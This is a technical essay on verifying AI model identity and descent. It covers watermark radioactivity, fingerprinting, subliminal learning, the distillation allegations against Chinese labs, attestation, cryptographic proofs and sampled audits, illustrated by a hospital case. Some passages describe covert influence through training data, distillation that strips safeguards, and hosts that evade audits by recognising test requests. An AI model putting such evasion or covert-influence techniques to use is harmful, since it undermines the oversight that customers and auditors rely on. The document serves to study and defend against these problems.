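| Access to the student | With a record of the exchanges | Without a record |
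|---|---|---|
| Weights | p below 10^−30 with 1% marked text | p below 10^−5 with 5% |
| Answers only | p below 10^−10 with 1% | p below 10^−5 with 10% |

A record of the teacher's outputs helps even if the student was never trained on most of it. When 5% of the fine-tuning data was marked, and that marked data made up only a tenth of the recorded text, the test on the weights still gave a p-value below 10^−30. The text-only test is more laborious because it scored 600,000 tokens out of about 1.5 million, which takes more than 10,000 queries if answers average 100 tokens.

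The mark also survived some further training. Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a student on data that was 10% marked, then fine-tuned it again on text written by people. The p-value rose from about 10^−15 to 10^−8, which is still strong evidence of the mark.

The design of the watermark made a bigger difference. For students trained entirely on marked text, scoring 30,000 tokens gave a p-value of about 10^−44 if each green list depended on one preceding token, 10^−10 if it depended on two, and only 0.04 if it depended on four. SynthID-Text, the basis of Claude's watermark, uses the previous four tokens. Sander and colleagues tested schemes other than SynthID-Text, and scoring more tokens would give stronger evidence, but the watermarks now in commercial use may be much less radioactive than the experiments suggest.

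A positive result shows that the student learned from marked text, but not how that text got into the training data. Users post chatbot answers online, and people paid to write training examples sometimes use a chatbot. The student's developer may never have queried the teacher, or even known that the teacher's text was in the data.

### Signals designed for distillation

The red-green scheme chooses its green tokens at random, so training on many of them may have little effect on a student. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) instead chooses tokens for their effect on a student. The teacher's developer doesn't know which model the student will be, so the method uses a proxy model and estimates how training on each possible next token would change the proxy.

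A token's value is roughly the dot product g · f, where g is the direction in which training on that token moves the proxy's weights and f is the direction that most strengthens the fingerprint. The teacher samples high-value tokens more often. The technique adapts an earlier defence that changed sampling in a similar way to make distilled students perform worse. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* reports reliable detection, but a proxy can only approximate a student whose architecture and training the developer has never seen.

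Hwang and colleagues didn't test whether their near-tie watermark passes to a second student trained on the marked model's answers. That student would have less to learn from than their student did, because someone copying a closed model usually gets only the tokens it outputs, not its probabilities for every token.

### When a student sounds like its teacher

If nobody planted a signal, the verifier has to rely on resemblance between the student model and its teacher. *The Deformation Laws of Neural Identity*, a preprint from Fall Risk AI, reports that patterns in a teacher's answers transfer to the student through distillation and fade with further fine-tuning.

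Abilities transfer as well. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that distillation significantly improved students' coding, reasoning and agentic work in the company's own research. It adds that Claude's safeguards do not carry over. A student can therefore resemble its teacher closely on programming tasks but hardly at all on dangerous requests, so a verifier could reach opposite conclusions depending on the test prompts.

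Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, shows how hard it is to interpret one model's resemblance to another. Users soon shared a screenshot in which K3 introduced itself as Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, then published a statistical analysis showing that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*.

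Moonshot may have trained K3 on Claude's answers, or K3 could have learned the name "Claude" from Claude's answers on public websites, much as Microsoft's Phi-3-mini came to call itself GPT-4. Claude may also have written some of the answers attributed to K3. Anthropic later alleged that Moonshot had been forwarding customers' requests to Claude. Running K3's published weights on a private machine would rule out forwarding, but it wouldn't distinguish deliberate distillation from training on public text.

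Subtler similarities have the same problem. Liu and colleagues warn that a model trained on data similar to another's can look as though it was trained on the same data. Two developers who use the same code repositories and textbooks may well get models that make the same mistakes. Many public training sets also contain answers from older chatbots, so two models can resemble each other because both were trained on a third model's answers.

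### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can even acquire traits from text that has no apparent connection with them. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, *subliminal learning*, in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reproduced it in four steps:

1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats, and the teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
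2. The experimenters discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune the student on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the system prompt.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not between models that had started from different random weights. A simplified version of their mathematical argument shows why the starting point matters. Let the student's weights be W and the teacher's be W + Δ, where Δ is small. On any input, their outputs differ by about JΔ, where J is a matrix that records how each output responds to each weight. A small training step that narrows this gap changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The dot product of this change with Δ is

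Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on number lists therefore pulls the student towards the teacher's weights, including whatever makes the teacher like cats. A student that starts from other weights has a different J, so the argument no longer applies.

The effect is also fragile. In one experiment by Nief and colleagues, training raised the rate at which a Qwen model named wolves from 8.9% to 50.4% when the test used the same system prompt as the training, but only to 12.9% when the prompt was empty. The effect depended on how many LoRA weights the researchers added, and it disappeared when they trained all the model's weights.

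Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, disagree on two points. They found some transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model, Pythia-160M, and they also found it between models with different starting weights. For each pairing, they measured how often a student gave the target animal a higher probability than any of the control students, which had learned from teachers without the preference:

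| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, with different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

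All these shares are well above chance, so transfer doesn't require a common starting point. But it was much weaker without one, and the strongest results between different Pythia models often came after so much training that the students got worse at language. Tang and colleagues also had students write text and teachers supply probabilities for each next token. A preference for bears then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. This result may matter for companies that distil their own models, but customers of a closed model rarely get such detailed probabilities.

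*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes subliminal learning as a form of covert influence, in which a human or AI reader would find little or no trace of the bias in the training data. A company therefore can't be sure that deleting every mention of a teacher's name removes the teacher's influence. The effect is also a poor test of origin. A developer could give a teacher an odd preference and look for it in suspected students, but a rise of one or two points in an unrelated model would be hard to tell from a preference the model already had.

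### The allegations against Chinese developers

A company that suspects distillation usually has other evidence in its records of who used its service. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In a memo to Congress earlier that month, OpenAI had accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distilling its models, according to Liu's CNN report *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (2026).

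Anthropic based its attribution on IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other firms, not on tests of the companies' models. It says it used the metadata to trace requests to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

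In September, Anthropic reported further campaigns by seven labs in China. It attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot. It also alleged that Moonshot had silently sent requests meant for Kimi to Claude, almost 300,000 in one ten-day period, and had saved at least some of the answers for training. If true, this was also a case of substitution, though an unusual one, because customers got a more expensive model than they had requested.

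The replies have mostly come from people outside the companies. None of the three firms had responded publicly to the February allegations when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba hadn't responded in June either, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Chen and Zhang quoted Tian Feng, a former research dean at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said distillation was common throughout the industry and the allegations were meant to hold China back. Distillation is common, but that doesn't show whether Alibaba used Claude without permission.

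In July, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable to develop Kimi K3. China rejected the claim and said its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). Moonshot denied the accusations (Antena 3 CNN, in Romanian). Researchers objected that nobody had published evidence for the claim (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, South China Morning Post, 2026).

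In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the claim in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named six companies and stated that Moonshot used "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3. Fable 5 came out in June and K3 in mid-July, so Moonshot had less than seven weeks to collect and use Fable 5's answers. That is enough time for some late fine-tuning, but most of K3's training can't have used them.

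The advisory's account of DeepSeek has a worse problem with dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in early 2025, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August of that year, with Anthropic releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions of V3, but then the advisory's period is wrong. The error doesn't refute the main allegation, but it is a good reason to want the underlying records.

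### What the logs leave out

Access logs have two advantages over behavioural tests. Common training data can't create a record of millions of requests, and the record shows which way the answers travelled. However, the logs stop when an answer leaves the teacher's server. Concluding from them that a particular Kimi model learned from Claude requires three further premises:

1. The accounts really belonged to Moonshot or worked for it.
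2. Moonshot trained on the answers.
3. The answers went into that particular model.

The second premise is plausible, since ordinary product testing would hardly need 23 million exchanges. Anthropic also describes systems for turning Claude's answers into training data. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't check any of the premises properly because it has published only its conclusions and selected details, not the logs.

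The Insider suggested that K3's origin might become clearer once Moonshot published the weights. The published weights would be useful for a radioactivity test, but only if Claude's answers carried a suitable watermark when Moonshot collected them. Comparing K3's weights with Claude's wouldn't help, because Claude's are secret and a student model's weights needn't match its teacher's anyway.

### What would justify "B was distilled from A"

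A planted signal can provide the best evidence from the student itself. The developer of A should keep the key secret, fix the test before examining B, and confirm that the test does not flag models known not to have trained on A's text. A very low p-value then justifies saying that B learned from A's marked text, directly or through another model. Calling B a distilled copy requires more evidence, because the test can detect the signal when only 5% of the fine-tuning data came from A.

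Without a planted signal, the verifier needs to know how closely B would resemble A by chance. The verifier can estimate this by comparing A with many models that can't have learned from it. If B resembles A more closely than any of 99 such models, the p-value is 1/100, provided that B would be comparable to them if it hadn't learned from A. That condition is difficult to meet. Models released before A are certainly independent of it, but they also learned from older text, so a newer model might resemble A more closely for that reason alone.

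A verifier could make a better comparison by training two students from the same base model on the same prompts, one with A's answers and the other with a different model's answers. Tang and colleagues used control students in a similar way. If B's resemblance to A is typical of the first student and very unusual for the second, distillation becomes a much better explanation than shared data. The verifier would still have to guess B's base model and prompts, and repeat the training enough times to learn how much the results vary.

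Records of B's training data could settle the question more directly. Anthropic has the answers it sent to suspected accounts, and a court or regulator could compare them with those records. A long answer that the teacher sampled at random is very unlikely to occur twice by coincidence, so a few thousand exact matches would show that the developer had trained on A's outputs. Matching the times and accounts could then show whether the developer collected the answers itself or found them on the web. A developer that wanted to clear itself could offer the same records to an independent auditor. The auditor would need some assurance that nothing was missing, such as a signed log made during training.

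## Combining the checks in one deployment

Training records can help show where a model came from, but not what a server is running today. Each kind of evidence covers only part of the path from a model's name to an answer, so a customer who wants to verify a whole deployment has to combine several. The table compares them using the four kinds of claim a provider can make by naming a model: file, computation, distribution and descent.

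| Check | Claim it supports | Access and cooperation needed | After fine-tuning | After distillation | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | The developer's own account of the model | A published document | Out of date | Doesn't cover the student | Nothing ties it to the endpoint |
| Signed hash | File | The model files and the publisher's public key | Stops matching | Doesn't match | The host can run another file |
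| Sampling watermark | None of the four, only that a key holder's sampler ran | The key or a detector | Lost without the sampler | Can leave faint traces | One mark can cover many models |
| Trained-in watermark | Descent | Text, the key, and a mark added before release | Usually survives light training | Uncertain | Altered copies pass too |
| Behavioural test | Distribution | Text and a reference | Often detects the change | Resemblance is ambiguous | Misses small changes, such as 8-bit weights |
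| Change detection | Same distribution as before | Repeated queries | Detects a switch made during monitoring | Detects a switch made during monitoring | Doesn't identify the first model |
| Recomputation | Computation, for logged answers | Weights, full prompt, settings and usually the seed | Stops matching | Doesn't match | Hidden prompts and software differences |
| Weight comparison | Descent | Both sets of weights | Survives even heavy training | Finds no link | The host can serve another copy |
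| Attestation | Computation | Protected hardware, readable serving code and a trusted hash | Stops matching | Doesn't match | Depends on the chip's security |
| Cryptographic proof | Computation | A provider that produces proofs, and a trusted commitment | Stops matching | Doesn't match | High cost, and a poor fit with ordinary serving |

A customer whose vendor has fine-tuned an open model needs two kinds of check from this table. Weight comparison still works after fine-tuning, so it can confirm which base model the vendor used. Because fine-tuning changes the hash, a hash check can confirm that the host has the vendor's final checkpoint and not an earlier or later one.

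### What each level of access allows

A customer who sees only the text output can usually detect a complete swap to another model family, but has little chance of detecting an 8-bit copy or a small share of diverted requests. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that many stronger methods assume access that customers don't have. Some need the model's internal values or trusted software on the server, and others need the provider to report honestly which model it used.

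Log-probabilities make small changes easier to detect, but the provider decides whether to return them. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* found that in March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned log-probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens, Google's Vertex AI for five, and Together AI for one. Anthropic, Mistral, Nebius and Amazon's Bedrock returned none. Some of these policies have probably changed since then, and a provider could switch the feature off to avoid this kind of check.

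*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a verifier could learn from a model's full set of logits. The user hides three random test tokens in the prompt, placed so that they don't affect the real text. The provider computes on encrypted or otherwise disguised input, so it can't tell which tokens are the test. The user then adds up the absolute differences between the logits for those tokens and values that a trusted party calculated in advance.

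Runs of the same model differed by at most 10.9. The smallest difference was 471 after one step of fine-tuning on one sample, and 3,499 for an 8-bit copy. The method therefore works very well for identifying an exact checkpoint, but it can't show whether one model was derived from another. The runs of the same model varied only in how many requests were processed together, so an honest host with different hardware or software might exceed the suggested threshold of 15 to 20. The method also needs public weights and a provider willing to run a slow privacy scheme.

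A developer that keeps its weights secret could deposit a copy with a trusted third party, such as an auditor or regulator. The third party could hash the file, compare it with a suspected parent model and run a reference copy for customers' tests. To recompute real answers, it would also need the developer's hidden prompts and sampling seeds, as Song notes.

Cryptographic proofs make most of this access unnecessary. Someone with access to the weights needs to confirm only once per version that the commitment belongs to the named model, whereas recomputation involves the third party in every check.

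Because a closed model's weights are secret, a customer without a third party or proofs usually has to get reference answers from the developer or a cloud company the developer has authorised. Comparing a reseller's answers with these can expose a dishonest reseller, but if the developer changes the model for everyone, the two will still match. Zhang and colleagues used official endpoints as the baseline in their audit of shadow APIs, and acknowledged that developers may fine-tune the models behind them without announcing it.

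### A hospital with a fine-tuned open model

Suppose a hospital buys an assistant that drafts discharge instructions. The vendor says it fine-tuned the assistant from an open model, B. An outside evaluator has tested the assistant for safety, and a cloud company hosts it. The hospital wants to know whether the evaluator's results apply to the instructions a patient will receive next month. That depends on four links.

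**From the stated base to the evaluated checkpoint.** The vendor's model card should name B and its version. To check this, an auditor downloads B, verifies the developer's signature on it, and compares its weights with the vendor's. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights so little that a true claim should produce a very clear match. The vendor may not want to give the hospital its weights, but it could show them to an auditor who agrees to report only the result.

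The auditor should also publish a hash of the file it examined, and the safety report should include the hash of the file the evaluator tested. If the hashes differ, the lineage result and the safety results may concern different checkpoints. B's safety results can't replace tests of the audited file, because fine-tuning can weaken safeguards.

**From the evaluated checkpoint to the served checkpoint.** If the host uses protected hardware, its attestation report can include a hash of the weights it loaded, which the hospital compares with the hash in the safety report. Protected mode reduces throughput by a fairly small amount. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama on one H100 GPU, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* measured a reduction of 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and 15.4% with one.

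Current attestation systems are typically unsuitable for large-scale use of frontier models whose weights take up several terabytes, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI's summary of a verification conference. A hospital's discharge assistant could well be small enough to avoid this problem, but the hospital would still have to trust the cloud company not to tamper with the chip.

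If the host can't provide attestation, the auditor can run the evaluated file as a reference and test whether the endpoint gives the same distribution of answers. This is weaker evidence than attestation, particularly for ruling out an 8-bit copy. If the host openly quantizes the model to save money, the hash will change, and the evaluator should test the quantized version.

An attested connection also verifies that each answer came from the served checkpoint, if the hospital has checked the encryption key and the serving code. Otherwise, the auditor can recompute a sample of logged answers, but would need the vendor's system prompt, the seeds and the patients' details, since all of these affect the answer.

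Recomputation raises a patient privacy problem because someone has to reread the conversations. The hospital could send invented cases instead, but a dishonest host might recognise them and treat them differently. Recomputing real answers on a machine inside the hospital would be safer, if the vendor is willing to put its weights there. Attestation avoids the problem because it doesn't require rereading the conversations.

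Vendors update models, so a check on this month's service may not hold next month. *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box Large Language Models in Healthcare* warns that local clinical teams often can't reliably detect silent version changes. It compares repeated behavioural testing to the way laboratories run control materials to check that their processes still work. For hospitals that use open models, *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* recommends considering a frozen version and testing again before any upgrade.

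The contract can specify the approved hash, so that the hospital's software won't connect if the attestation report contains a different one. Change detection is still useful because the vendor could rewrite the system prompt or change the temperature without changing the hash of the weights, and patients might notice that more than a small change to the model.

The assistant can also get worse without any change on the vendor's side. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* lists new analysers, reporting formats, patient populations and clinical workflows among the local changes that can make an earlier evaluation less valid. A change detector that sends the same prompts every day won't detect any of these, so the hospital also has to review how the assistant performs on current cases.

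### The same hospital with a closed model

If the vendor instead builds the assistant on a closed model and sends the hospital's requests to it through a cloud company, the hospital can check much less.

| Link | Fine-tuned open model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Stated base to evaluated checkpoint | An auditor compares the weights and the evaluator records the hash | Unverified, apart from the developer's documentation |
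| Evaluated to served checkpoint | Attestation, or a comparison with a reference copy | Partly checked, by comparing the vendor's service with the developer's endpoint |
| Served checkpoint to each answer | Attested connection, or recomputation of a sample | Unverified, apart from the model name returned with the answer |
| This month's service to next month's | Fixed hash and change detection | Change detection only |

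Comparing the vendor's system with the developer's endpoint can reveal that the vendor or a reseller has substituted a cheaper model. For a fair comparison, the hospital needs the vendor's system prompt or a way to query the model without it. Even then, a match doesn't show that either endpoint is running the checkpoint the evaluator tested. The evaluator probably had no access to the weights either, so the safety report may identify the model only by name and date.

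*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* notes that vendors of closed clinical models sometimes don't disclose even a detailed version identifier. It advises researchers to report the version string they were given and the exact dates of use, and to keep transcripts or a frozen sample of outputs where possible. It also advises them to say when a vendor doesn't guarantee that the version will stay the same.

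A hospital can use such a sample as its own reference. If it tests the assistant thoroughly in March and saves several answers to each prompt, it can check in April whether new answers have the same distribution. If they do, the hospital can say it found no change since the March tests, within the limits of the method. That may be more useful to a doctor than the model's name, but it isn't evidence that the name is right.

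The developer could do much more by publishing a signed commitment and giving the evaluator and the hospital proofs. This isn't yet available for Claude, for example. Ticong reports that Anthropic hasn't announced plans to add FlashProve to commercial services, and that the public code is an unmaintained research project.

### How many answers to check

Proving every answer is too expensive for most services, but a customer can request proofs for a random sample. Suppose a host sends 5% of requests to a cheaper model and can't produce valid proofs for those answers. Each randomly chosen answer has a 95% chance of being genuine, so the chance that 60 random checks all miss the substitution is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%.

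More generally, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − αd)ᴺ

where α is the share of requests that the host substitutes, d is the chance that a check detects a substituted answer, and N is the number of checks. For sound proofs of complete answers, d is practically 1. If the host substitutes only 1% of requests, 60 checks catch it just 45% of the time, and a 95% chance requires 299.

If the hospital sends 2,000 requests a day, checking one in 1,000 gives 60 checks in 30 days. Help Net Security reports an overhead of 72 to 94 times for FlashProve, so proving one request in 1,000 would add about 7% to 9% to the GPU time for processing prompts. The total cost of serving the hospital would probably rise by a smaller percentage.

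The estimate also assumes that the host proves requests in full batches of 24. FlashProve is about six and a half times slower when it proves one request at a time, so proving each request separately would add roughly 47% to 61%. At two checks a day, the hospital would have to wait 12 days to fill a batch, unless the host combined the hospital's checks with other customers'.

The number of checks needed depends on the rate of substitution, not on how many requests a customer sends, so small customers pay proportionally more. At the same checking rate, a clinic with 200 requests a day would get only six checks a month, which gives a 26% chance of detecting substitution in 5% of requests. To get 60 checks a month, it would have to check one request in 100, which would add 72% to 94% to its costs. Several clinics could share their results, but a host that cheated only one of them might escape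 notice.

These calculations depend on four conditions:

1. The host gives its answer, and commits to any records needed for the proof, before it learns whether the customer will check that request.
2. The host can't predict which requests the customer will choose.
3. A missing proof counts as a failed check.
4. Honest answers almost always pass.

In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) designed an audit around the first two conditions. The provider commits to its model in advance, then returns a commitment to its logits with every answer. An auditor sends requests that look like an ordinary user's and demands a proof only after receiving the answers. A hospital can make its audit harder to detect by choosing from its own genuine requests, because the host then has no test requests to recognise. It should choose them at random, since a host could learn a fixed schedule.

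The third condition stops a host from blaming a technical fault whenever the customer picks a substituted answer, but it makes the fourth essential. If 1% of honest answers failed, an honest host would fail at least one of 60 checks 45% of the time, as often as a host that substituted 1% of its requests. The proof system therefore has to fit the software that serves the answers. FlashProve's strict rule would be useless here because it rejected every ordinary reply tested, and FlashProve's length limit would exclude many hospital requests that contain a patient's notes.

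Song sets a suitable target for FlashProve-Next, which works with ordinary serving software. An honest service should fail to produce a proof at most once in 2²⁰ answers, or about once in a million. At that rate, the chance of a false alarm in 60 checks would be about 1 in 17,000. The system is still too immature to have shown that it can meet this target in daily use.

Guo and colleagues' test instead allows for rounding errors. For each token in a checked answer, the provider proves how far its logits were from those of the full-precision model, and the test flags the answer if too many of the differences are large. With the threshold set for an estimated false-positive rate below 1 in 100,000, the test flagged 42% to 99% of answers from a smaller model, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of answers from an 8-bit copy.

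These lower values of d require more checks. If 5% of requests go to a smaller model, about 140 checks give a 95% chance of catching at least one, even at the lowest of these detection rates. If they go to an 8-bit copy, the same chance could require about 4,600 checks. Guo and colleagues consider an auditor who makes 3,000 checks a day and tolerates up to three flags. If the provider cheats on 10% of requests and the test detects 1% of those, the auditor has about a 35% chance of getting more than three flags on a given day. The chance that the provider stays within that limit every day for 30 days is about 2 in a million.

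Logging reduced the provider's throughput by no more than 1%, but each check took 400 to 900 times as long as producing the answer. That is practical only if checks are very rare, and Guo and colleagues assume that fewer than one in 100,000 requests is checked. The paper's abstract describes the method as working without trusted hardware, but the prototype runs the checks inside a protected Intel processor. Customers would still have to trust the chip until a cryptographic proof replaces it.

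For the hospital's own fine-tuned model, attestation looks like the better choice today. It covers every answer and reduces throughput by a few percent on a busy server, whereas FlashProve would use more computing capacity than that to check only one answer in 1,000. Proofs make more sense for a customer who doesn't trust the chip or the people with physical access to it.

### When the checks disagree

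Two results can seem to contradict each other when they concern different claims. If the vendor's weights match B's but the endpoint's answers don't, the vendor probably fine-tuned B, as it said. If the attested hash is right but an equality test fails, the host may be running the right model with the wrong chat template. The customer should first write down which claim each result supports, then check whether all the claims could be true together.

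Gemini-2.5-flash on shadow API E shows why this helps. The service passed LLMmap's fingerprint test even though its accuracy on medical exam questions collapsed, and its answers were only 1% further from the stored fingerprint than those from Google's endpoint. An equality test found a difference on two sets of harmful requests but not on mathematics or science questions. These results suggest that the service didn't reproduce Google's, although the underlying model may have been genuine. For a hospital, the collapse in medical accuracy would be reason enough to stop using the service, whatever its cause.

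When two results do concern the same claim, the customer should consider how often each test is wrong. In the controlled trial by Zhang and colleagues, LLMmap missed 5% of substitutes and wrongly flagged 3% of honest endpoints, while the equality test missed 18.7% and wrongly flagged 4.7%. Suppose that 5% of endpoints are dishonest and the two tests make independent mistakes:

| Result | Chance of substitution |
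|---|---|
| LLMmap raises an alarm, equality test not run | 63% |
| Both raise an alarm | 97% |
| LLMmap raises an alarm, equality test passes | 25% |

If LLMmap raises an alarm but the model then passes the equality test, the probability of a substitution falls greatly but is still 25%, five times the starting rate. These figures apply only to the kinds of substitution in the trial. Equality tests often miss an 8-bit copy, so a pass would hardly change the probability that one is in use.

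Zhang and colleagues recommend avoiding an endpoint as soon as it fails any of four stages: fingerprinting, an equality test, repeated benchmark runs and a check of the company's registration. If their errors are independent, the first two stages alone would reject about 7.5% of honest endpoints. That rate is acceptable for a researcher who can easily use another service, but accusing a company of fraud calls for at least a repeat of the test with the host's settings and prompt template matched.

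The assumption of independence is often the weakest part of such a calculation. Zhang and colleagues describe their evidence as covering four independent dimensions: fingerprints, equality tests, performance, and metadata such as response times. But all four use the official endpoints for comparison. If a developer had changed an official endpoint at the wrong moment, several tests could have raised false alarms together.

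Two independent tests that each have a 5% false-positive rate will both flag the same honest endpoint 0.25% of the time. If they share a reference that has a 2% chance of being out of date, and an outdated reference makes both tests raise an alarm, the chance of two false alarms rises to about 2.2%, nine times as high. Adding more tests that use the same reference can't bring the chance that they all raise a false alarm below 2%.

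A shared reference can also produce false passes, even in stronger checks. If the vendor supplies both the model file and the hash the hospital expects in the attestation report, a match shows only that the vendor was consistent. The hospital should get the expected hash from the evaluator who tested the file.

*AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that meaningful assurance will probably require combining approaches that rely on different trust assumptions and fail in different ways. For the hospital, this could mean an attested hash from the evaluator, a behavioural comparison with answers saved during its own tests, and regular reviews by clinicians. An error in the saved answers wouldn't affect the hash, and a stolen signing key wouldn't affect the clinicians' judgement. If the hash matched but the answers changed, the hospital would know to ask about the prompt, the settings and the serving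 software before suspecting the weights.
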